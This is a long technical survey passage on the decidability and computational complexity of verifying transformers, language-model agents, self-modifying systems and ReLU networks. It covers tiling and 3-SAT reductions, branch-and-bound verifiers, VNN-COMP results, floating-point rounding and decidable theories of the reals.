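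They prove the problem undecidable for an expressive class of transformers, using a tiling puzzle with finitely many kinds of tile, rules about which may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. The input lists the tiles of a triangle row by row, with one tile in the top row, two in the next, and so on. The positional encoding gives each tile its position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i, from which two layers work out its row and column. A third layer compares each tile with its neighbour in the same row and with the tile in the same column of the next row. A fourth gathers the results, and the transformer accepts if every rule holds. Tiles can encode the run of a Turing machine, with each row showing the tape at one step, so no algorithm can tell for every set of rules whether a valid triangle exists.

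This construction needs exact positions, attention that can single out one position, and inputs of unlimited length. The numbers grow only polynomially with the input length n, so a constant multiple of log n bits is enough to store them exactly, and the problem remains undecidable at that precision. For a million tokens, that is a constant multiple of about 20 bits.

The proof uses "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open what happens with the smooth softmax weights of real models. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that two layers of softmax attention suffice for undecidability, even without positional encoding. Attention that weighs all positions equally can compute what fraction of the tokens are a's. A second layer can average over all positions, using that fraction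 at each b and zero elsewhere, which gives the product of the fractions of a's and b's. Transformers can therefore test whether the numbers of a's, b's and other tokens satisfy a polynomial equation. An algorithm that could always tell whether some input passes such a test could also tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this.

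Fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same limited number of bits, makes the problem decidable. Such a transformer can distinguish only finitely many situations, so if its positional encoding also repeats, any very long input it accepts must contain a stretch that can be removed without changing the verdict. This is the repeated-state argument applied to input length instead of running time. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that if a transformer of this kind accepts at least one input, it accepts one of at most exponential length. An algorithm therefore needs to search only up to that length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

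The table lists these results alongside the lower bounds. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory.

| Assumptions | Is there an algorithm? | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of any length, exact arithmetic | No | Undecidable |
| Inputs of any length, logarithmic precision | No | Undecidable |
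| Inputs of at most n tokens, cost measured against n | Yes, in NP | NP-hard |
| The same, cost measured against the number of digits in n | Yes, in NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME-hard |
| Fixed width, repeating positional encoding | Yes, in NEXPTIME | No matching bound proved |
| Fixed width, arbitrary positional encoding | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard |
| Fixed precision, masked attention, no positional encoding | Yes, in EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE-hard |

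The lower bounds for inputs of at most n tokens apply to classes that include the expressive transformers used in the tile proof. No matching bound exists for repeating encodings because the proof needs a transformer that rejects inputs longer than the tiling. Its encoding would have to run the length of the tiling without repeating, which would make the transformer larger because the period counts towards its size.

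Bergsträßer and colleagues proved the result in the last row. In their model, a mask restricts each position to attending to earlier ones (or to later ones), and attention can pick the nearest match. They describe a small program that can be translated into a transformer and accepts only inputs that count correctly in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a separator after each number. At each separator, the program looks back to the previous one and checks that the number has gone up by one. With four digits the count has sixteen entries, and with forty it has about a trillion. By stacking such counts, they obtain transformers of polynomial size whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) tokens. Testing on shorter inputs would produce only rejections, however long it continued.

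NEXPTIME is provably larger than P, so the NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE bounds rule out a fast general algorithm without relying on any unproved conjecture. But these bounds apply to families of transformers whose inputs can be extremely long. A model with a window of 100,000 tokens belongs in the third row, where ruling out a fast algorithm requires assuming that P differs from NP.

### Agents and the memory around a model

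A deployed language model usually works inside other software, and Cui and colleagues show that this software can matter more than the model. If the software replaces old text with a short summary whenever the context window fills, the whole system is no more powerful than a finite automaton and cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same. If the software instead keeps the full text in a queue and slides the window along it, the system can compute anything a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input. It is then decidable whether the system halts on any given input, but not whether it accepts any input at all, because an input can contain a complete run of another machine for the system to check.

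External memory that the model can read and write removes the limit altogether. So does a tool that runs Python programs, no matter which model calls it.

Qiao and colleagues build such an agent from fixed-precision transformers. In each cycle, one transformer determines whether to stop, another computes the next step of a Turing machine, and simple tools write the result to memory. In a small experiment with arithmetic expressions, agents that did one operation at a time were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate on expressions with 30 operators than the same models answering in one go.

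If a model can write code, keep files and call tools, an auditor who has inspected all its weights has inspected only one component of a larger system. The auditor cannot tell from the weights how much memory that system can use. Any disk is finite, but an agent with a cloud account can rent another. If nobody sets a limit, the system is best modelled as a machine with unlimited memory, and no algorithm can answer every question about what such agents will do. A storage quota that the agent cannot change makes halting decidable again. But with a quota of one terabyte, the files alone have 2^(8 × 10^12) possible contents, which is far too many to check. In practice, an auditor has to verify some simpler property of the system, such as having no tool that can send a payment.

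### Every finite machine, or this one?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), Gumbau Mezquita argues that undecidability applies even on finite hardware. The argument rests on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can list all and only the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as towns joined by roads. A first-order sentence makes a claim about the objects in a structure, for instance that every town has a road to some other town.

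The proof relies on the halting problem. A complete record of a halting run is a finite structure whose objects are moments and tape cells. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes such a record, and this sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts. Its negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever. An algorithm that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would eventually identify every machine that runs forever, which is impossible.

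Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite hardware configuration as a finite structure. Exhaustive search can decide whether a system is safe on one configuration, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a system is safe on every finite configuration. Gumbau Mezquita offers this as an answer to Melo and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 to avoid undecidability by restricting AI to finite machines that always halt.

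The mathematics is sound. Pérez-Acle illustrates it with a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. On a computer with a given amount of memory, the program eventually runs out of memory and stops, so anyone with enough time can find out whether it performs the operation on that computer. The program is safe on computers of every size if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

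An auditor rarely needs a guarantee for computers of every size. A limit of 10^30 bits, far more than all the storage on Earth, covers any machine the auditor will encounter, and an algorithm could check the finitely many configurations within it one by one. Gumbau Mezquita anticipates this argument and correctly notes that checking all sizes up to n, for every n, brings the undecidable problem back, but the auditor needs only one sufficiently large n. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation the search requires, which was already prohibitive at 300 bits.

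Gumbau Mezquita separately argues that checking even one fixed configuration is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, but assumes without proof that safety specifications need a very expressive logical language. Gumbau Mezquita also infers from P ≠ PSPACE that no method can take less than exponential time, but that inequality would rule out only polynomial-time methods.

### Systems that modify themselves

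The same paper addresses whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites itself. It represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. The main theorem assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, that a program which never outputs anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status stays the same. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same status after the change".

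A program that does nothing complies with most prohibitions, including "never open valve 3", so the theorem as stated does not cover those prohibitions. Rice's theorem still gives the same conclusion if the idle program stays safe while some other safe program becomes unsafe.

The paper's own example refutes Gumbau Mezquita's next inference, that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the rule produces a successor that answers only on input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right for every program known to be safe. The undecidable question in the example is whether the original program is safe.

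The inference holds for other rules of self-modification. Suppose each version of a system contains the text of a program p, and its successor runs p and then opens the valve. Even if the current version is certain not to open the valve, the successor is safe only if p never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every p. Whether self-modification prevents an auditor from verifying a system therefore depends on the rule that governs the modification.

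Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A counterexample is a system that alternates forever between two programs, one answering in English and the other in French, each with a proof that it never opens the valve. The system's behaviour keeps changing, but the two proofs together guarantee that it never opens the valve.

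*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) likewise uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can soundly and completely certify general intelligence, and that schemes in which a system certifies its own generality as it improves itself are "ill-posed". But a self-improving system does not have to judge every possible program, because it can reject any successor whose safety it cannot establish. If it installs a successor only when a sound checker has accepted a proof that the successor is safe and will keep the checker and this rule in place, the guarantee carries over from each version to the next.

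## How hard is it to check one fixed network on every input?

An ordinary ReLU network takes a fixed number of real-valued inputs and stops after one pass through its layers, so the undecidability results do not apply to it. There are infinitely many possible input values, but the network's behaviour on them divides into finitely many cases. An auditor with the weights and enough time can check each case to establish whether any input violates a specification. But the number of cases can double with each extra unit, and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest networks.

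### Searching for a counterexample

The verification problem is to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network violates a given linear specification. A linear specification combines inequalities between weighted sums of inputs and outputs, using "and" and "or". *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build any such specification into the network, so that the question becomes whether a single output can reach zero.

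Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ feed three hidden units, p, q and r:

p = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)

q = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)

r = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

The output is y = 0.24p + 0.84q + 0.97r + 0.07. The inputs 3 and 2 give 3.049, and the inputs 4 and 9 give 9.026, so the network seems to approximate the larger of its two inputs. Suppose the specification requires the output to be less than 0.5 above the larger input for all inputs between 0 and 10.

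Each hidden unit is either on, when it passes its total through, or off, when it outputs 0. Once an auditor fixes which units are on, the whole network is linear. With p and r on and q off, it reduces to

y = 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07

This formula holds wherever x₁ is at least 11.3 times x₂. Finding the point in that region where y exceeds x₁ by the most is a linear program, the problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. The solution here is x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0, where the output is 10.853, so the network violates the specification.

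The other patterns contain no violations. All the counterexamples lie in a thin triangle that covers about 0.8% of the allowed inputs, and testing a hundred random inputs would miss it about 43% of the time.

The pattern "p on, q off, r on" is a certificate of the violation. It takes one bit per hidden unit to write down, and a checker can test it by solving one linear program, so the verification problem is in NP. The offending input would also serve as a certificate, because any pattern that contains a violation contains one whose coordinates are fairly short fractions, not real numbers with infinitely many digits.

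An exhaustive search would solve a linear program for each pattern. Three units have only 8 patterns, but 300 units have 2^300, which is far too many to check.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is also NP-hard, in the paper that introduced a verifier called Reluplex. They did so by converting 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause offers three conditions, of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false", and requires at least one of them to hold. The problem is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Here is a formula with two clauses:

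(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let a, b and c be the inputs of a network. The clause "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 if any of them is 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, so the clause "not a or not b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) − c), which simplifies to 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1). The network's output y₁ is the sum of the two results, which is 2 when both clauses hold.

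The inputs of a network can also be fractions, and this would ruin the conversion. If every variable is ½, the three conditions in any clause add up to 1½, so every clause of every formula appears to hold. The network therefore needs a way to detect fractions. For each variable x it computes

ReLU(e − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + e) − e

where e is a constant below ½, say ¼. Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero at the two ends and negative everywhere else. At x = ½, for example, both ReLU terms are 0 and the result is −¼. The network adds up these expressions for a, b and c to produce a second output, y₂, which is 0 only if all three inputs are 0 or 1.

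| a, b, c | y₁ | y₂ | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | "a or b or c" fails |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | "not a or not b or c" fails |
| ½, ½, ½ | 2 | −¾ | The inputs are fractions |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | The formula is satisfied |

The specification is that no inputs between 0 and 1 give both y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 0. Any counterexample is a solution of the puzzle, so the network meets its specification if the puzzle has no solution. The same method turns a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with v inputs and 2v + c hidden units (eight hidden units in this case). A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete.

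Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later fixed flaws in both parts of the original proof, that the problem is in NP and that it is NP-hard. Their paper shows that the problem is NP-complete "even for the simplest neural networks". *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem is hard even for a network with one hidden layer and a single output.

These theorems cover all ReLU networks, but the hard cases in the proofs are networks built to encode puzzles, and training might never produce anything like them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (July 2026) rejects a related hope, that hard cases are so fragile that small random changes to the weights would make them easy. Theorists have used this kind of fragility to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its terrible worst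 cases.

Even networks built from logic puzzles are often easy to check when the puzzles are small. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest between verifiers, uses 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas because the organisers know the right answers in advance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools answered all 100 correctly. The formulas had up to 100 variables, which is too many to try every assignment.

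### Bounding and splitting

Verifiers succeed on such cases by ruling out many patterns at once. For example, the specification for Bollig's network could instead be that the output stays below 11 for all inputs between 0 and 10. The network meets this specification, since its highest output is 10.853, and the verifier's task is to prove that it does.

A verifier begins by bounding each unit. The total entering p lies between 0 and 5.3, so p always passes its input through unchanged. The total entering q lies between −1 and 11.3, and the total entering r lies between −10.3 and 10.3, so either unit could be on or off. Putting each unit's largest possible value into the formula for y gives an upper bound of about 20.8. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because q is largest when x₂ is 10 and r is largest when x₂ is 0, so no input maximizes both.

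The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, r off and r on. If r is off, its term disappears and the same calculation gives at most 10.83, which is below 11 and covers every pattern with r off. If r is on, the bound is still too loose, so the verifier also splits on q. With q on, the network reduces to 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07, which is at most about 10.01. With q off, the earlier formula gives at most 10.853. The bound is below 11 in all three cases, so the proof is complete without checking all eight patterns separately.

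This procedure, called branch and bound, is sound because every bound is correct. It is also complete because, once every unit is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact maximum. Each split can double the number of cases, so the worst case is still exponential. The main challenge is getting bounds tight enough to avoid most splits.

The strongest tools use sloping lines instead of fixed upper and lower limits. If the total t entering q lies between −1 and 11.3, then ReLU(t) is never above the line 11.3(t + 1)/12.3, and never below the line αt for any α between 0 and 1. Replacing each uncertain unit with such lines bounds y by a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, which accounts for q and r depending on the same x₂. This lowers the initial bound from 20.8 to about 15.1. After the split on r, the case with r on has a bound of 10.853, so splitting on q is unnecessary.

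α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, works on this principle. It adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds and processes the calculations on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it can also pass the problem to a conventional optimisation program.

The running time of such a tool depends more on the number of uncertain units than on what the network does. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen used this in Relusplitter, a program that turns a network into one with more uncertain units that computes exactly the same function. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how long they take to verify. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 problems in the Relusplitter set, while an older tool, NNV, solved fewer than half.

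Most verifiers also search directly for counterexamples by following the slope of the output towards a violation. An entry called SuperSimple combined a standard search with one round of bounding and never split a case. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but produced only 27% as many proofs that a specification held (544 against 1,982). Most of the effort in a modern verifier goes into proving that no counterexample exists.

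### What the tools can handle

Each problem in the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. In 2025 the main track had 16 sets of problems and the extended track had 9, and the verifier α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the main track grew to 24 sets with 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It also solved all 245 problems in the extended track. Vibecheck came second in the main track, with 3,108 solved. Two researchers built it in two months, with an AI model writing the code.

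The share solved varies a great deal from one set to another, as these results for α,β-CROWN in 2026 show.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
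| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

When researchers first tried to verify the collision-avoidance networks, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many as VGG-16, but they contain smooth functions, which are harder to bound than ReLU. The set of allowed inputs also matters. In some of the VGG-16 problems, only one pixel can change, so most units are either always on or always off.

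A set of problems enters the main track only if at least half the competing teams vote for it, and its proposers choose the networks and time limits, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often verification would succeed elsewhere. One proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained to be robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on about 5% of the questions overall and on 14% for one of the six networks.

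The scores also depend on trusting tools that report that a specification holds, because the organisers can penalise such a report only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 specifications for the vision transformers held, and received full marks. Yet α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 of them, and ACT solved fewer than a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems. The proposers had already removed nearly every transformer problem with a known counterexample, so other tools were unlikely to expose a mistaken "holds". The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every "holds" verdict.

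VGG-16 was the largest network in both years. Language models with published weights reached a trillion parameters in 2025 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models also use attention and other smooth functions throughout, and the specifications people care about, such as "never gives dangerous medical advice", are not inequalities between numbers.

The competition's sentence classifiers come closest to this kind of question. One is meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. To test the small network, researchers generate rephrasings of a sentence, convert them to numbers, and draw a box around the results. The specification requires the network to classify every point in the box the same way. α,β-CROWN proved this for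 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

The mathematics so far treats weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but a deployed network runs in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. A property proved for the exact network can therefore fail to hold for the deployed one.

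A property proved for a network in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a computer, even if the network has only one hidden unit. Suppose the unit computes ReLU(x + 100,000,000) and the network outputs that value minus 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, the output equals x for every x between 0 and 1, so it is provably at least 0.5 whenever x is. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000 and outputs 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The running network therefore violates the proved property for every x from 0.5 to 1.

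Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that ordinary networks are vulnerable too. They took image classifiers that a complete verifier had certified as robust around particular images, and searched for inputs near the edge of what the verifier had allowed. Because of tiny rounding errors, they found misclassified images inside regions where the verifier had ruled them out. They also constructed networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results. A verifier that calculates in floating point adds a second source of error, since its bounds may be slightly too tight.

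In 2025, the competition's organisers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, because computers may add a long list of numbers in different orders and the order affects the rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the contest twice. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to violate the specification when the organisers ran it. Under the lenient rule, it could fall short of a violation by up to a millionth. More counterexamples were accepted under the lenient rule, and these contradicted more proofs. The number of answers marked incorrect rose from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 2 to 20 for another tool, CORA, although neither tool's verdicts had changed.

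For 2026 the organisers adopted a compromise. A counterexample that violates the specification exactly, in a fixed version of the software, overrules any proof. One that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against tools that reported a proof. The published totals suggest that this has happened. Among 50 problems about an adaptive cruise control system, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 and Vibecheck reported counterexamples for 17. That is 51 answers for 50 problems, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least one, and neither received a penalty.

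One remedy is to widen every bound enough to cover the worst possible rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Widening the bounds makes them less precise, and the auditor must also know which operations the deployed system performs and in what order. Those details depend on the software and the chip, so the auditor cannot learn them even from full inspection of the weights.

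### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how much time a verifier needs on the hardest networks. Theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for that, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables.

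In October 2026 AI models at two companies refuted it. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow describes the algorithm that OpenAI announced. For a formula with n variables, its running time is roughly

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is what the hypothesis had ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model found without human input. By late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary proof that, as Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, takes only 18 pages.

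ReLU verification is still NP-complete, because the conversion from 3-SAT does not depend on the hypothesis. The new running time still grows much faster than any polynomial.

Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, however, have lost their justification. The conversion in the worked example produces 2v + c hidden units, and under the hypothesis 3-SAT remained exponentially hard even when the number of clauses was only a fixed multiple of the number of variables. Together, these implied that an exact verifier must, in the worst case, take time exponential in the number of hidden units, which may still be true.

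Having few inputs also limits how many cases a verifier must check. Each unit in a layer divides the input space with a single flat boundary, so with d inputs, the number of regions that n units create grows at most roughly as n^d. The layer therefore cannot produce all 2^n on/off patterns. For 300 units and 5 inputs, the maximum is about 20 billion regions, far fewer than 2^300, and a verifier can check them one by one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that this brute-force method is "basically best possible" in how its running time depends on the number of inputs.

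Arguments that brute force is optimal in this sense generally rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Fortnow gives the standard example of finding k people in a group of n who all know one another. The obvious method takes about n^k steps, and the hypothesis implied that no algorithm could have an exponent that grows more slowly than k. Without the hypothesis, nothing rules out a verifier whose exponent grows more slowly than d. The refutation does not provide such a verifier, and Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

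Auditors would struggle to verify networks faster with the new algorithm, because its improvement appears only for enormous formulas. If the constant C were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 0.97n, hardly better than trying every assignment. Older algorithms for 3-SAT already take only about 1.31^n steps, which is 2^(0.39n). On the same assumptions, the new algorithm would overtake them only when n had more than 160 digits.

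The other obstacle is that a 3-SAT algorithm can only be used on a network after the network has been translated into a 3-SAT formula, with variables for the intermediate results of its arithmetic. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, where the new algorithm brings no improvement because the translation adds too many variables. A collision-avoidance network from the competition has 300 hidden units and 13,000 parameters. Even at a modest ten variables per parameter, the formula would have 130,000 variables. Going through the patterns of the original network takes at most 2^300 linear programs, so the translation would help only if the new algorithm's exponent were below 0.23% of the number of variables.

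## How does the mathematics of a domain affect what can be checked?

Checking a ReLU network against a linear specification takes only addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers, so a verifier can always reduce the problem to linear programs, even if there are far too many to solve. Other systems involve more complicated functions. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, sigmoid units compute exponentials, and the position of a robot's hand depends on the sines of its joint angles. Squaring makes checking slower but still possible. Nobody knows whether a general method exists for exponentials, and it has been proved that none exists for sines.

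Logicians compare these cases by asking which *theories* are decidable. A theory is the set of all true sentences about some kind of number that can be written in a fixed vocabulary, such as +, × and < together with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". It is decidable if an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence in the vocabulary is true. A search for a counterexample corresponds to an *existential* sentence, which claims that there are numbers with some property and contains no "for every".

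| Numbers and vocabulary | Example | Decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers with + and < | Can this ReLU network's output exceed 10? | Yes | NP-complete for existential sentences; at least exponential time for all sentences |
| Real numbers with +, × and < | Is 2v at least v²/12 for every speed v from 0 to 30? | Yes | NP-hard and in PSPACE for existential sentences; at least exponential time for all sentences |
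| Real numbers with +, ×, < and eˣ | Can this sigmoid network's output exceed 0.9? | Unknown; yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true | No bound known |
| Real numbers with +, ×, < and sin x | Do the waves sin x and sin(√2·x) ever peak at the same x? | No | No algorithm |
| Whole numbers with + and × | Does y² = x³ − 2 have a solution? | No | No algorithm |

A "no" in the table applies to the sentences in a vocabulary taken together, so we can still know the answer for a particular one. For example, the two waves never peak together, because that would make √2 a ratio of two whole numbers.

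### Multiplication

Alfred Tarski proved, in work published in 1948, that the theory of the real numbers with + and × is decidable. His method removes variables from a sentence one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, a condition without x. Tarski found a mechanical way to do this for every combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. Once no variables remain, the sentence is a statement about particular numbers, such as 3 < 5, which a computer can check.

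The result can be more useful than a yes or no. Suppose a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it stops within v²/12 metres from a speed of v metres per second. Its controller follows the two-second rule, keeping a gap of 2v metres. The gap is long enough to stop in at all speeds up to m exactly when 2v is at least v²/12 for every v from 0 to m. Removing v from this condition leaves m ≤ 24, so the rule is safe up to 24 metres per second, about 86 kilometres per hour, and fails above that.

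The running time of Tarski's own procedure outgrows every fixed tower of exponents. George Collins found a much faster one in 1975, but its running time still grows roughly as 2^(2ⁿ) with the number of variables n. Sentences that switch only a few times between "for every" and "there is" are easier to decide. John Canny showed in 1988 that polynomial memory is enough for sentences that use only "there is". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, lists a result that places sentences of the form "there is an x such that for every y" in the counting hierarchy. This hierarchy is a family of complexity classes built up from #P and contained in PSPACE.

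The kind of number matters as much as the operations. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5, the fractional solution x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and infinitely many real solutions. Tarski's method can determine whether any polynomial equation has a real solution. Matiyasevich's 1970 theorem showed that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers, and another paper in the October release extends his result to equations that are guaranteed to have at most one solution. The case of fractions remained open for decades. The usual strategy was to use an existential formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody managed to find one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model avoided this obstacle and proved that no algorithm exists for fractions either, in a 62-page proof that builds on two other new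 results.

### The exponential function and Schanuel's conjecture

Tarski also asked whether the theory stays decidable when eˣ is added. The obstacle is telling whether two quantities are exactly equal. In *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues trace many problems back to one task: given a polynomial p and some positive fractions, decide whether p is greater than 0 at the logarithms of those fractions. A computer can calculate the value to more and more digits until its sign is clear, but if the value is exactly 0, the calculation never ends. Stopping early is risky because two quantities can be extremely close without being equal. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from one by less than a trillionth.

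In the 1960s Stephen Schanuel conjectured, in effect, that exponentials satisfy no algebraic relations beyond those that follow from the ordinary rules of algebra. Suppose a weighted sum of the complex numbers β₁, …, βₖ, with rational weights, is 0 only when every weight is 0. Under the conjecture, these k numbers and their exponentials include k numbers that together satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients other than 0 = 0.

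The logarithms of 2, 3 and 5, for example, meet the condition because whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. Their exponentials are 2, 3 and 5, each of which satisfies a simple equation such as x − 2 = 0. Under the conjecture, the three unrelated numbers must therefore be the logarithms themselves. No nonzero polynomial is then exactly 0 at those logarithms, so the digit-by-digit calculation always ends. Number theorists generally believe the conjecture but expect it to be extremely hard to prove. Karimov and colleagues point out that nobody has proved even the special case that e and π satisfy no polynomial equation together.

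Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie used Schanuel's conjecture in 1996 to show that the theory with eˣ is decidable. Their algorithm lists the consequences of a set of axioms while searching for approximate solutions to equations and trying to prove that an exact solution lies nearby. It stops when it has confirmed either the given sentence or its negation. They needed the conjecture only to show that the algorithm always stops. If the conjecture is false, the algorithm may be incomplete, running forever on some sentences, but it is still sound, since every answer it gives is correct.

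They also found that decidability is equivalent to a weaker statement, which says that an algorithm can always compute a certain gap from a system of equations and one further expression. If the expression's value at an isolated solution of the system is closer to 0 than this gap, the value must be exactly 0. Such a gap always exists, but it is unknown whether an algorithm can always compute one.

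Whether the theory of the real exponential field is decidable was still an open problem in the autumn of 2026. In March, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) gave a new set of axioms for the theory in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, again assuming Schanuel's conjecture. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still described decidability as Tarski's conjecture, and the October selection of OpenAI's results in logic does not include a solution. Researchers can sometimes answer narrower questions without assuming Schanuel's conjecture. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti removed the assumption from a proof about risk in games of chance, where the exponentials take a restricted form.

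### Why sine breaks decidability and the exponential does not

With sine in the vocabulary, a formula can pick out the whole numbers among the reals. Karimov and colleagues give this one:

x is a whole number exactly when, for every w, sin(w) = 0 implies sin(xw) = 0.

The zeros of sine are the whole-number multiples of π, so a real number x is a whole number exactly when sin(xw) = 0 for every w with sin(w) = 0. For example, x = 2.5 fails this condition because w = π gives sin(2.5π) = 1. The theory of the real numbers with sine can therefore express "this polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers". An algorithm for deciding the truth of every statement in the theory would contradict Matiyasevich's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has such a solution.

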